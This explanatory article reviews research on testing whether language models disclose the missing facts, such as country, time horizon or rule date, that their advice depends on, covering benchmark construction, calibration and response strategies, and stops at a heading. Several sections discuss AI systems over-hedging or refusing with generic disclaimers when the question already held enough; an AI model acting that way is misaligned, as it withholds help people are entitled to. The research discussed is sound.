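# Testing whether language models say what their advice depends on when jurisdiction, time horizon or data are missing

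## What is missing when a question names no place, period or data?

People now ask chatbots many of the questions they once took to a lawyer, a bank, a pharmacist or an engineer. The language models behind these chatbots, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, often have the general knowledge for a good answer but tend to lack the details of the user's situation. A lawyer asks where a client works before advising on a dismissal, but a chatbot user may never mention it, because it seems too obvious or because they don't know it matters. Researchers have built tests that leave a decisive fact out of a question and check whether the model's reply lets the user see what the answer depends on.

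Four short questions show the problem:

- Can my employer dismiss me without notice?
- Should I put my savings into shares?
- Can I take ibuprofen for my back?
- Will this plastic seal hold outdoors?

How much notice an employer must give before a dismissal depends on the country. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal statute on pay and hours, does not require notice, according to the US Department of Labor's *Wages, Pay and Benefits*. A separate act covers some layoffs, and some states may have their own rules. British employees have a legal minimum. *Dismissal or redundancy*, guidance from Acas, Britain's public advisory body on workplace rights, puts it at one week after a month's service, one week for each full year from two years onwards, and twelve weeks from twelve years. A worker with seven years in the job therefore has a right to seven weeks' notice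 in Manchester, but to none under the federal act in Houston. Even within Britain, the answer depends on length of service and the reason for dismissal, since an employee dismissed for gross misconduct loses the right to statutory notice.

The question about savings doesn't say when the person needs the money. Share prices can drop steeply and take years to recover, which is a serious problem for a house deposit due in eighteen months and a much smaller one for a pension thirty years off. The question about ibuprofen leaves out the person's health and whether they are pregnant. Most healthy adults can take it for a few days, but it can harm someone with poor kidney function, and doctors advise against it in later pregnancy. The question about the plastic seal omits the temperature range over which the plastic was tested. If that range was 0 to 60 °C, the tests are little help to a buyer in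 northern Finland, where winter temperatures fall well below freezing.

### When the answer depends on the context

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, a collection of questions whose answers vary with place or date, gave this dependence a simple form. Take a question *q* and a context *c*. The correct answer is a function of both:

a = f(q, c)

A question depends on a type of context if changing the value of that context can change the answer. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States, so the question depends on place. Zhang and Choi consider only place and date, one at a time. Advice needs a longer context that includes every relevant fact, such as country, length of service, holding period or kidney function.

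The system usually has some of those entries already, from the question, earlier conversation or a file. *C* is the set of contexts that remain plausible given these. A question is underspecified if f(q, c) takes more than one value as *c* ranges over *C*. Each fact that the question leaves out is a missing element. A missing element is material if its plausible values, with everything else held fixed, lead to different correct answers.

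Without the word "plausible", that definition would cover nearly every question. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that all queries are somewhat ambiguous. The people who labelled questions for SituatedQA disagreed about "when were electric trains introduced", which has one answer for the world and a different one for each country. Test writers must also decide how different two answers must be, which is easy for yes-or-no questions. For numbers, *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about Indian mutual funds, counts an element as material when changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance. Plausibility has no such threshold, so test writers have to judge it, usually by working out the answer under each value they think a real asker might have.

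*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ordinary ambiguity, which is a property of the words, from underspecification, which depends on both the words and the context. The same query can therefore be underspecified in one setting and fully specified in another. For example, the dismissal question leaves much less open when asked on the staff help page of a firm in Leeds, where the system already has the employee's contract and start date.

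In a study of trivia and search questions, *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) use a broader notion, calling a question underspecified when nobody can settle its interpretation without more context. They include questions with a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an unclear reference (the Giants of football or of baseball), an unclear perspective, or an unstated standard, as in a request for the best smartwatches. A question that omits the country fits the first category reasonably well. The ibuprofen question fits less well, because everyone understands what it means and the missing information is a fact about the person's body. This is a good reason to define the problem by whether missing information would change the answer, and to treat unclear interpretation as a special case.

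The scoring rules of *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle requests for information, treat the jurisdiction as unknown unless the question contains an explicit cue to a country. For the US, the name of a state or a mention of Medicare or the W-2 tax form is enough. The language of the question is weak evidence of jurisdiction. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) points out that immigrants and international students often write in the language they find easiest, which may have nothing to do with the law they live under.

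### Horizon and rule date

In a request for advice, "when?" can refer to the horizon or the rule date. The horizon is the period over which an answer is meant to hold, such as an investor's holding period, the span of a prognosis or the years a seal must last. The rule date determines which law, guideline or data the answer uses. A five-year survival rate for a cancer has a horizon of five years, but its data come from patients who fell ill some time ago. Treatment may have improved since, so the figure can have the horizon a patient wants and still be out of date.

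An upcoming change in British employment law shows how an answer can depend on the rule date. According to the UK government's guidance, *Unfair dismissal rights*, the length of service an employee needs for protection against ordinary unfair dismissal falls from two years to six months on 1 January 2027. An employee with one year's service therefore lacks that protection if the job ends on 31 December 2026, but has it if the job ends a day later.

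Indian capital gains tax changed in a similar way in July 2024. Yadav and colleagues give both versions of the rule for long-term gains on listed shares: 10% of the gain above 100,000 rupees a year until 23 July 2024, and 12.5% of the gain above 125,000 rupees from then on. For an investor with no other such gains, and ignoring an additional 4% levy, the tax on a gain of 500,000 rupees is 40,000 under the old rule and 46,875 under the new one. The tax on a gain of 225,000 is 12,500 under both rules, and the tax on a gain of 90,000 is zero under both. The rule date is therefore material for the largest gain but not for the other two. No fixed list of facts an assistant must always have can be quite right, because whether one fact matters depends on the others.

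Yadav and colleagues list the ways a financial question can be incomplete, and they separate jurisdiction, horizon, and the date of the rules and data. However, they group a figure's as-of date with the horizon. It works like a rule date because it determines which data the answer uses and is unrelated to how long the investor plans to stay invested.

A question can have a clear time horizon but a rule date that nobody can supply. For example, someone may plan to sell shares in ten years, but nobody yet knows the tax law of 2036.

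### Who has the missing fact?

That last example matters because the right response depends on where the missing fact is.

Often the user knows the missing fact but did not state it. A worker knows which country they work in, and a saver probably has some idea of when they will need the money. The model can ask a short question, or it can cover the likely cases and let the user pick the one that applies. Which approach serves people better is a separate question, but both work because the user can supply the missing fact in seconds.

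Sometimes the system works from records that lack a fact the advice depends on, such as a patient's file with no kidney test or an investor's profile with no tax residence. The system may wrongly treat the missing fact as a "no", for example by assuming that a patient is not pregnant because the file does not mention pregnancy. It should look for the fact in other records or through a tool and, if it cannot find it, tell the user what is missing and how to get it. Asking the user may not be enough, since many people do not know how well their kidneys work and would need a blood test to find out. Yadav and colleagues describe a sensible order of work for an investor's question: gather the facts about the investor, apply the rule to those facts, and use the version of the rule in force.

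Sometimes the missing data do not exist. If no one has tested the seal below freezing, the user cannot supply the result. A useful response gives the tested range, identifies anything beyond it as extrapolation, and names the test that would answer the question. Yadav and colleagues want the system to decline when the available data cannot answer the question at all.

One question can involve more than one of these situations. The buyer of the seal knows how cold the winters get, but nobody knows how the plastic behaves at that temperature. A system that asks only about the climate and is told "minus thirty" has a fact it needs, but it still fails if it then gives a confident yes.

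### Why a confidence score does not reveal the gap

One could treat missing details as a matter of ordinary confidence and have the model hold back when its confidence is low. Researchers already measure models' confidence in their answers, and they usually judge these scores by calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct.

The trouble is that one number mixes two sorts of doubt. Cole and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is fixed, and write the probability of an answer as a sum over the possible meanings *d*:

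P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) · P(d | q)

The same sum works if *d* stands for the asker's country. Suppose the worker with seven years' service asks about dismissal without naming a country, and a model puts the chance that the asker is American at 0.9 and British at 0.1. Suppose it also gives a probability of 0.98 to "no notice" in the US, leaving state law aside, and 0.98 to "seven weeks" in Britain. The overall probability of "no notice" is then at most 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.88. A second model could give the same score to a worker who says they are in the US, because it is uncertain about the federal statute. The first system needs the worker's country, whereas the second needs to look up the law, and asking the worker a question would not help.

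Better calibration would not fix this. If 90% of the people who ask are American, "no notice" is right for about that share, so a score of 0.88 is nearly accurate. The model passes the usual test of calibration but gives the wrong answer to every British worker who asks. Calibration is an average over everyone who asks, so it doesn't show whether the answer is right for the person in Manchester.

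The two countries lead to different answers, so the separate terms on the right of the formula would show the problem. A single score attached to the answer contains only the sum of those terms.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty by what a system should do about each. If the model lacks knowledge, the system should hold back or consult an outside source. If the question is unclear, it should ask the user. If the question has many good answers, such as a request for an animal that lives in the desert, the model's probabilities spread over camels, scorpions and others, and nothing is wrong. All three can produce a low confidence score. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about the number of levels in a video game. The answer is 256 if the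 question means all the levels and 21 if it means those before the difficulty stops rising. A method that treats disagreement among a model's sampled answers as a sign of error will flag this question as a probable error, even though both answers are right and the question is incomplete.

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into the kind that more knowledge can reduce and the kind inherent in the task. Goloburda and colleagues note that the uncertainty caused by an unclear question does not fit this split well. For example, a worker can say where they live in one reply, but a model cannot learn this from more training on employment law.

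### Silent assumption and over-hedging

Scope disclosure means telling the user which material missing element the answer depends on. A system can do this by asking for the element, stating an assumption or giving an answer for each case. The closing advice to "consult a professional", common in chatbot replies, is not scope disclosure because it doesn't tell the user what could change the answer. WildSEEK's standard is fairly lenient, requiring about the least a reply can do and still point to the missing country. It excuses a reply full of American rules if the reply prominently acknowledges that they are American or prompts the user to check local rules.

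A system makes a silent assumption when it answers under one value of a material missing element and does not say so. Yadav and colleagues call their version of this "frame collapse" and stress that it is hard to catch because the figure in the answer does come from the data, so checking it against the data will confirm it. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants in Canada correcting chatbot tax advice that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. Such advice can state American law accurately and still be useless to the person who asked.

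The opposite error is over-hedging, which means asking for facts or adding caveats when the question already contains what the answer needs. If a worker writes that they have spent seven years with a firm in Manchester and that the firm is closing their department, the model should not ask which country they are in. It also should not ask an Indian investor with a gain of 90,000 rupees, and no others that year, whether the sale came before or after July 2024. Over-hedging wastes time, and a reader who sees caveats on every answer cannot tell which one matters. A system that asked for more information before every reply would be close to useless, but it would get full marks on a test made up entirely of incomplete questions because it would never make a silent assumption.

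## How is a test question with something missing built?

Test writers try to write two versions of each question to catch systems that ask for more information even when they don't need it. The complete version supplies every material fact, and the incomplete version leaves out at least one. If the versions are otherwise identical, the missing information is the most likely reason for any difference between the replies.

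### One legal question from start to finish

The British rules on notice make a convenient example because the answer is a number and Acas publishes the rule. The test writer begins with a question whose answer they can look up. An invented one might read:

> I've been an employee of a firm in Manchester for seven full years. The firm is closing my department and making me redundant. What is the minimum notice it must legally give me?

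The answer is seven weeks. The question writer then uses the guidance, not memory, to list the four facts the answer depends on: the person works in Britain, is an employee, has seven full years' service, and is not losing the job for gross misconduct. In other fields the list can come from a training manual for benefits officers, the rules on what a financial adviser must learn about a client before recommending an investment, or the inputs to a clinical formula.

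In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) used the rules for the 29 kinds of event that Minnesota hospitals must report to the state. They broke each clause down into the conditions that decide whether an event is reportable, and then into the facts that establish each condition. A language model drafted these lists from the official guide, and people corrected them.

The writer then removes one fact, in this case the length of service:

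> I'm an employee of a firm in Manchester. The firm is closing my department and making me redundant. What is the least notice it must give me by law?

This is harder in a longer message, where other details can reveal the missing fact. If the worker also mentions joining on their eighteenth birthday and turning 25 last week, anyone can work out the seven years. *PROSE* (2026), a study of how models predict the outcome of criminal cases, includes written rules to prevent this. No remaining fact may stand in for the deleted one or reasonably imply it. The edit also must not contradict the deleted fact, so in the worker's case an editor could leave out the length of service but could not write that the worker has only just started. The editor must record the deleted words and explain why the remaining facts cannot supply the missing one.

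Then comes the materiality check. The writer works out the answer at several plausible values of the missing element:

| Length of service | Least notice |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 1 week |
| 3 years | 3 weeks |
| 7 years | 7 weeks |
| 15 years | 12 weeks |
| 20 years | 12 weeks |

The answers differ, so the length of service is material. If the worker said they had been there "well over fifteen years", the exact figure would not be material, because the legal minimum is twelve weeks for any service that long. That message looks incomplete but needs no follow-up question, so it is a good test of over-hedging.

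Removing the reason for the dismissal gives another incomplete version, since the answer is seven weeks for redundancy and none for gross misconduct. One complete question can therefore yield several incomplete ones. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), which tests legal advice across 24 US jurisdictions, has 58 complete questions and 144 incomplete variants, or about 2.5 variants per complete question. Practising attorneys annotated them.

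The writer has to work out the answers to both versions from the rule. Running a model on both and calling the fact material if the reply changes doesn't work, because the model can fill the gap with a guess or something it remembers from training, which is the behaviour the test should catch. In the development data of *SELD* (2026), a study of what gets lost when software shortens a text, deleting either the key sentence or a control sentence left the model's answer unchanged in 63 to 78% of pairs.

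Finally, an expert reads both versions. An employment lawyer would check the complete version for anything else that could change the answer. For example, a contract can promise more notice than the law requires, so the question asks for the legal minimum. In the incomplete version, the lawyer would confirm that nothing left in the message settles the answer and that a real person asking the question might be in any of the situations considered.

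Two patient safety experts reviewed a sample of PSEBench. They agreed with the verdict on 28 of 30 complete cases, and agreed that 29 of 30 incomplete ones left the verdict open. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that one bad item in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in six. The experts reviewed the cases jointly, so their answers don't show whether they would have agreed independently.

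### Proving that exactly one value is missing

For problems in logic and arithmetic, a writer can prove that something is missing. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, describe a problem by its variables *X*, the values *D* that each variable may take, the constraints *C* that link them, the assignments *A* (the values the problem supplies) and the target *y*. The problem is underspecified if *C* and *A* together do not determine *y*. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now:

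y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

Nobody can compute *y* without x₀, the number of eggs Janet started with. Li and colleagues call a set of variables sufficient if knowing their values would determine *y*. Here x₀ alone is sufficient. Every underspecified problem in QuestBench has a smallest sufficient set of one variable, so one more value is always enough. QuestBench also includes some complete problems as controls. The model picks from a list of options. For Janet's problem, it can ask for x₀, ask for x₁, or say that no question is needed, and only asking for x₀ is correct.

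The question about notice fits the same scheme. Let *s* be the number of full years of service and *w* the weeks of notice. For an employee with at least two years' service,

w = min(s, 12)

and the incomplete version withholds *s*. The difference is that Janet's subtraction is in the problem, while the rule on notice is in British law. A model that doesn't know the rule has no reason to ask about *s*, so a test of advice measures legal knowledge along with the ability to spot a gap.

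The complete version of a problem helps to separate failing to solve it from failing to identify what is missing. Li and colleagues restored the missing value, had each model solve the resulting problem, and then looked at question-asking only where the model had succeeded. On the logic problems, this hardly changed how often models chose the right question, so they failed to identify the missing fact even in problems they could solve. The best model chose correctly on 50% of the logic problems, while several scored above 95% on arithmetic written as equations. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

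Human annotators first solved each arithmetic problem and threw out any that were ambiguous or whose published answer they could not match. Three annotators then turned each problem into equations, and software checked that these gave the right answer. Li and colleagues withheld one necessary value and any irrelevant details, and annotators edited the wording to fit.

QuestBench also has planning problems about stacking blocks. In some of these, as in the message from the employee with over fifteen years' service, the missing fact doesn't change the answer. A block's starting position is unknown, but the shortest plan is the same wherever the block starts, so the correct choice is that no question is needed.

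### Other ways to leave a fact out

Deleting one fact from a complete question gives the writer the most control, but it is slow because someone has to know the rule behind every question. It is quicker to write questions without cues from the start, as Wang and Suresh did with prompts that name no country. Such prompts are good for finding out what a model assumes, but they have no original answer to compare with, so a writer who wants complete versions has to write one for each country.

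Even when a writer builds the question by deleting facts, the results depend on which facts are deleted. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tests deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, on requests with one key detail removed or blurred. Removing a limit on the request's scope lowered scores substantially. Removing a user's preference usually had a smaller effect, often too small to distinguish from chance. An average over both kinds of deletion therefore depends on how many of each the test contains.

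Cutting an existing message short requires no knowledge of any rule. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 medical conversations from HealthBench, a public OpenAI test set, and removed the second half of the user's last message in each. A program can do this to thousands of messages, but nobody chooses which fact is removed.

A test writer can remove the whole case description from a multiple-choice exam question. Afrasyab did this to questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, leaving only the final question and the answer options, and added an option for "not enough information". The format is easy to score because a program can check which letter the model chose. However, the instructions included a hint that a patient would not give, that one option might indicate missing information.

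Removing so much can also make the gap too obvious. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) criticizes GSM8K-Abstain for this. GSM8K-Abstain is a set of school arithmetic problems that keeps the final question but removes the whole story before it, so a model needs very little understanding to notice that the numbers are missing.

A test can also hide the fact in a source that the model may consult. In PSEBench, a second language model has the facts of the case, answers questions that those facts cover, and replies "unknown" to anything else. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses a simulated patient whose answers are written in advance, so a given query always gets the same reply. This method suits cases where a patient's record lacks a fact that another source contains. It shows whether the system looks for the fact, but gives less evidence of what the system would tell a user if no source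 had it.

### How construction goes wrong

Cutting text does not always remove a fact that matters. Afrasyab checked the 33 distinct prompts behind a sample of 50 responses from the HealthBench experiment and found that 14 were still answerable, so answering them directly was not a mistake. Seven of the 33 were administrative or rewriting tasks, such as polishing a sentence, where clinical uncertainty is the wrong thing to look for. These groups can overlap. Afrasyab made the judgements alone but published them so that others can check them.

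Of the 33 cuts, 24 fell in the middle of a word. One prompt ended "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", and a reader needs no medical knowledge to see that something is missing. Another cut removed the request from a message about blood test results, which stopped at "I'd like".

Shortened prompts that can still be answered also make scoring less consistent. Across all 50 shortened prompts, all four automated judges agreed on 65% of replies to the prompts that were still answerable, compared with 88% of replies to those that were truly incomplete. Afrasyab recommends removing one named clinical variable and keeping the prompt fluent, which is the method used for the notice question above.

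Removing the case description worked even less well with MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions. Its questions are short, and what remained was enough to answer them, so the test counted reasonable answers as failures. Four models failed to choose "not enough information" on 86 to 92% of items, compared with 10 to 20% on MedQA. A materiality check on each item would have shown that the cut left the correct answer unchanged.

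Writers can also list facts that the answer does not need. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a simulated user reveals the details of a task one message at a time, and the conversation counts as incomplete until every necessary detail has appeared. Eight annotators found that some of the details listed as necessary only confirmed the default. A model could safely answer without them but would have lost marks for doing so. After repairs and the removal of other faulty items, 423 of the 504 conversations remained.

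Success on obvious gaps may not carry over to subtle ones. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) studied programs that decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They trained one on examples in which a placeholder stood where the evidence should be. It recognised new placeholders perfectly, but none of 54 human-checked cases in which the evidence was on the right topic but did not settle the claim. This was a small classifier with narrow training, so a general chatbot may do much better. Even so, the result shows that a perfect score on blank spaces may not predict whether a model will notice that a fluent message lacks one fact.

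Subtle cases are also harder to make. People checked 250 candidates for that study and rejected 10.8%, including some where the evidence did settle the claim.

Deletion can leave traces even when the text reads well. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier only surface features, such as length and the number of words a passage shares with the question, and measured how often it ranked the complete set of passages above the incomplete one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.96 when all the supporting passages were removed and 0.92 when one was, but only 0.57 when a name was changed and nothing was deleted. The study used passages of evidence, not users' questions, but if an incomplete question is always shorter than its complete version, length alone can likewise reveal which is which.

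Their remedy is to add a control version of the question, edited without removing any evidence needed for the answer. For the worker in Manchester, a writer could add that the firm makes office furniture, then delete that detail in one version and the length of service in another. If a system reacts when the furniture detail is deleted, it is reacting to the edit itself rather than to missing evidence.

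### Complete questions that are not complete

Questions from an ordinary benchmark may not work as the complete versions, because a question can have a published answer and still lack details needed to answer it. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify 3,824 questions from four widely used sets. It flagged as incomplete 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions often require several facts. The question in the title of their paper, about the richest club in the championship, doesn't give a date or say which championship. The published answer is Manchester City, and a model that answered Leicester City was marked wrong.

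They then had language models rewrite the flagged questions to fill in the missing details. Scores mostly rose, and GPT-4o's score on the HotpotQA set went from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model had seen the published answers, so the gains are an upper limit on what clearer questions would achieve.

Using such questions as controls would add noise to a test of scope disclosure and also bias it in favour of the silent assumptions it is supposed to detect. A system that asks which championship the user means is behaving well, but its response would be scored as over-hedging, while a system that guesses the question's intended meaning would get full marks.

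The exact shares are uncertain. The classifier was right on 71% of one labelled set and 77% of a smaller, expert-checked set. If it wrongly flagged 23% of complete questions everywhere, it would have flagged about 23% of TriviaQA even if every question there were complete, but it flagged only 15.9%. Its error rate must therefore vary between sets, so no single correction will fix the figures. Not every flagged question lacks a fact about the user, because Huang and colleagues use a broader notion of underspecification. Still, the shares are large enough that complete versions need the same expert check as incomplete ones.

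### A checklist for test writers

- Look for cues that restore the missing fact, and look again after any rewording. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a test of questions about data tables, uses a language model to paraphrase its questions and gives it a list of forbidden words so that it cannot put a missing column name back in. A writer who removes the country from the notice question must take out "Manchester" and probably "redundant", which is a British way of describing a layoff.

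- Ask whether a real person would leave the fact out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people without a lawyer may omit facts because they don't understand which ones matter. A worker might well not mention whether they are an employee or a contractor, but is unlikely to forget to say that they are losing their job.

- Mix obvious gaps with subtle ones and report the results separately. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of language models, includes a set of incomplete legal questions with 64 of moderate difficulty and 80 difficult ones.

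- Include questions with several missing elements. Those in Thomson have between one and six. In one, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the question leaves out both the state whose law applies and who owns the goat. ODUTQA-MDC has 5,095 complete questions, 7,892 with one kind of gap and 12,118 with a mixture, so its results can show whether a system stops after finding the first.

- Check how missing elements affect each other. If the worker's dismissal was for gross misconduct, the length of service no longer changes the notice, so a system that asks about the reason first may not need to ask anything else. A scoring key that always requires both questions would penalise it.

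- Include cases where more facts would not help. PSEBench has 257 in which the facts are all there but the reporting policy is silent or contradictory. The right response is to pass the case to a person, and a system that keeps asking for details has misunderstood what is missing.

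## What should a system say when something is missing?

Test writers also have to decide which replies to an incomplete question count as good. Suppose someone writes:

> I lost a civil case in a US federal court. How long do I have to appeal?

The answer depends on who the parties were. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to judge legal answers from language models, give the rule. An ordinary civil appeal is due within 30 days of the judgment, but the limit is 60 days if the United States or a federal agency was a party. These invented samples show five ways to reply:

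| Response | Sample |
|---|---|
| Ask | "Who was on the other side? The deadline is longer if it was part of the federal government." |
| State an assumption | "You have 30 days from the judgment, assuming the federal government wasn't a party. If it was, you have longer." |
| Give a conditional answer | "You have 60 days from the judgment if the federal government or one of its agencies was a party, and 30 days if not." |
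| Give only what holds in every case | "If you file within 30 days of the judgment, you'll be in time whoever the other side was." |
| Decline | "I can't give you the deadline without knowing whether a federal agency was a party. The judgment should name the parties." |

The conditional answer works well here because there are only two cases and the user probably knows which one applies. It works badly when the answer differs in every country, or when a phone has to read the list of answers aloud. ConditionalQA is an early source on conditional answers. Yadav and colleagues describe it as a set of questions about which conditions apply.

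Advice that holds in every case doesn't rely on an unstated assumption, but it can still mislead. Someone who reads "file within 30 days" on day 40 may give up, even though they have 20 days left if the opposing party is a federal agency. Explaining that 30 days is the safe choice because the deadline depends on the opposing party would prevent this.

### Why "consult a lawyer" is not enough

All the samples except "file within 30 days" refer to the missing fact, but a generic disclaimer does not. "Consult a lawyer" could just as easily follow a question about a will or a parking fine, so it is not evidence that the model noticed something was missing.

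Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three replies to each of six legal questions: one that applied a default rule, one broad refusal, and one limited to what the law supports. In one question, a person who had lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asked whether they had 30 days to appeal. The refusal advised consulting a lawyer and contained nothing false, but it failed because it left out the 60-day rule. The other five refusals failed through the same kind of omission.

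The default answer passed only once, when the user had said that the other side was a private company and the 30-day rule did apply. The two researchers wrote and graded the replies themselves, so the exercise illustrates their standard but is not evidence of how real systems perform.

A referral can still be useful if it tells the user what to ask, as in "Check with the court clerk whether the 60-day limit applies, since you sued a federal agency."

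### Which response should come first?

Researchers recommend different orders for the steps a system should take when something is missing. Yadav and colleagues, who work on financial questions, want a system to start with whatever it already knows about the investor. If that doesn't settle the matter, it should state the basis of its answer and name the alternatives that would change it. For example, if a mutual fund is sold in two versions with different fees, the system should give the return for each version and label them. It should ask for the missing information only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data are insufficient to answer the question.

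Wang and Suresh, who study questions about public rules and services, put more weight on asking. When the location is missing, they want the system to ask for it or state which place the answer covers. They also count a reply that names several jurisdictions as cautious.

Taranukhin and Shwartz prefer a system to give limited information about the procedure and ask for the missing details when a member of the public leaves out the jurisdiction, dates, parties or stage of a case. In their example, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. A good reply offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, but asks for the tenant's location and the date they gave notice before stating any deadline.

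Under the paper's broader argument, a legal claim needs "warrant", meaning that the authority behind it must exist, apply in the right place, be current, have the legal status the system gives it, and support the claim. A reply can combine answering, narrowing the claim, asking a question, warning, abstaining and correcting a false premise. Abstaining normally means withholding only the unsupported conclusion and helping with the rest. On a high-risk question, a reply that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for its choice of response. A useful question alongside an overconfident claim gets only limited credit, as does a refusal when the system could have given a narrower answer.

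The disagreement is smaller than it looks. For the tenant, a system following Yadav and colleagues would normally have to ask for the country, because it has no basis for choosing one and there are too many to list. For the federal appeal, the same system would give both deadlines, and Taranukhin and Shwartz would likewise accept a reply that gives the ordinary rule and marks its exception. The appropriate reply depends largely on how many plausible values the missing element has and how strongly the context favours one.

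### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, tells models to weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking a question. They should look for the missing fact in the context or in trusted outside sources before asking the user. A model should usually attempt an answer and tell the user what information would improve it, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

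Two of the examples in the *Model Spec* show where OpenAI draws the line:

- When a user wants popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction if the user meant another Rochester. OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply only by asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota.
- When a user wants the roster of the Giants, the model may ask which team they mean, since the name belongs to baseball teams in the US and Japan and an American football team. Guessing is a violation unless something in the context supports the guess, such as a record that the user is a fan of the San Francisco Giants.

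OpenAI doesn't explain why the two cases differ. Presumably users are much more likely to mean one Rochester than the other, while no single team is the obvious choice. In an example closer to advice, the model is given a blurry photo of a pill bottle. OpenAI says it should ask for the name of the medicine, and rejects both a flat "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen.

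OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is hard to apply when the right answer depends on facts about the user that the system doesn't have. A bare "30 days" is a confident right answer for someone who sued a private company, but a confident wrong answer for someone who sued the Department of Veterans Affairs. A conditional answer would be right for both.

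These instructions are defaults that a developer or user can override, even implicitly, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests to measure how well the models follow it. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* again in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes mention no change to the guidance on clarifying questions, but they also refer to other small changes without listing them.

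OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for a model OpenAI has since replaced, suggests that developers instruct the model to point out when a question is ambiguous or underspecified. The model should then either ask up to three precise questions or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. This is stricter than the advice on Rochester, because the model has to flag the ambiguity every time.

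### Weighing a question against a mistake

Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a guideline for designers of AI products, gives the example of an assistant that doesn't know whether to call Bill G. or Bill C. Asking can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. The same comparison applies to advice, but a system can also state an assumption and answer on that basis, and how much trouble that causes depends on the reader.

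In an example with invented numbers, the most likely assumption is right with probability 0.8. A wrong answer lowers the user's utility by 10, being asked a question lowers it by 1, and reading a stated assumption lowers it by 0.1. Suppose that users who notice a wrong assumption get the right answer with no further loss of utility, and that everyone who is asked a question can answer it.

| Response | Average cost |
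|---|---|
| Silent answer | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Question | 1 |
| Stated assumption, if 70% of affected users notice the mismatch | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.7 |
| Stated assumption, if 30% notice | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.5 |

The assumption is wrong for 20% of users. Stating it is better than asking if more than 55% of those users notice it, and worse if fewer do. Stating it is also better than saying nothing, unless almost everyone overlooks it.

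The stakes matter just as much. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100, stating an assumption beats asking a question only when more than 95% of affected users notice the mismatch. If the penalty is 2, even an answer that doesn't state its assumption has an average penalty of only 0.4, and asking is the worst choice. The question about colleges in Rochester is roughly like this second case, since a user who gets the wrong list loses a few seconds.

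A conditional answer can have an even lower loss. If reading each extra case adds 0.1 and every user finds the case that applies to them, an answer with two cases has a loss of 0.1. An answer that covers all 50 US states has a loss of 4.9, which is much worse than asking a question.

The most likely assumption isn't always the best one. Imagine a help page for veterans where 80% of the people who ask about appeals had a case against a federal agency and have 60 days to file, while the other 20% have 30 days. If the system assumes 60 days, that 20% may miss their deadline. Suppose a missed deadline does 10 units of harm and rushing unnecessarily does 1. Silently assuming 60 days then does 2 units of harm on average, while silently assuming 30 days does 0.8. Thirty days is therefore the better assumption, even though it is usually wrong. Like the general advice to file within 30 days, this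 calculation leaves out people who are already past day 30.

The weak point in all these calculations is the share of users who notice. The researchers who recommend the different orders did not base their recommendations on measurements of that share. Yadav and colleagues did not test whether readers act on the figure that a reply puts first. Wang and Suresh examined models' replies but did not measure whether people relied on them. Taranukhin and Shwartz leave checking their risk weights against harm to actual users for later work.

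A developer could give people replies that rest on a stated assumption that is wrong for them and count how many notice. The result would probably depend on the assumption's wording and position, and on whether the reader has any reason to think it matters. A Canadian who sees "under US law" in the first line will probably notice, but a worker who reads "assuming you are an employee" may not realise that they are legally a contractor.

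The burden of answering a question and the harm from a mistake would be harder to estimate, because both vary so much between people. One person may lose a few hundred dollars by appealing late, while another may lose their home.

### Objections to asking

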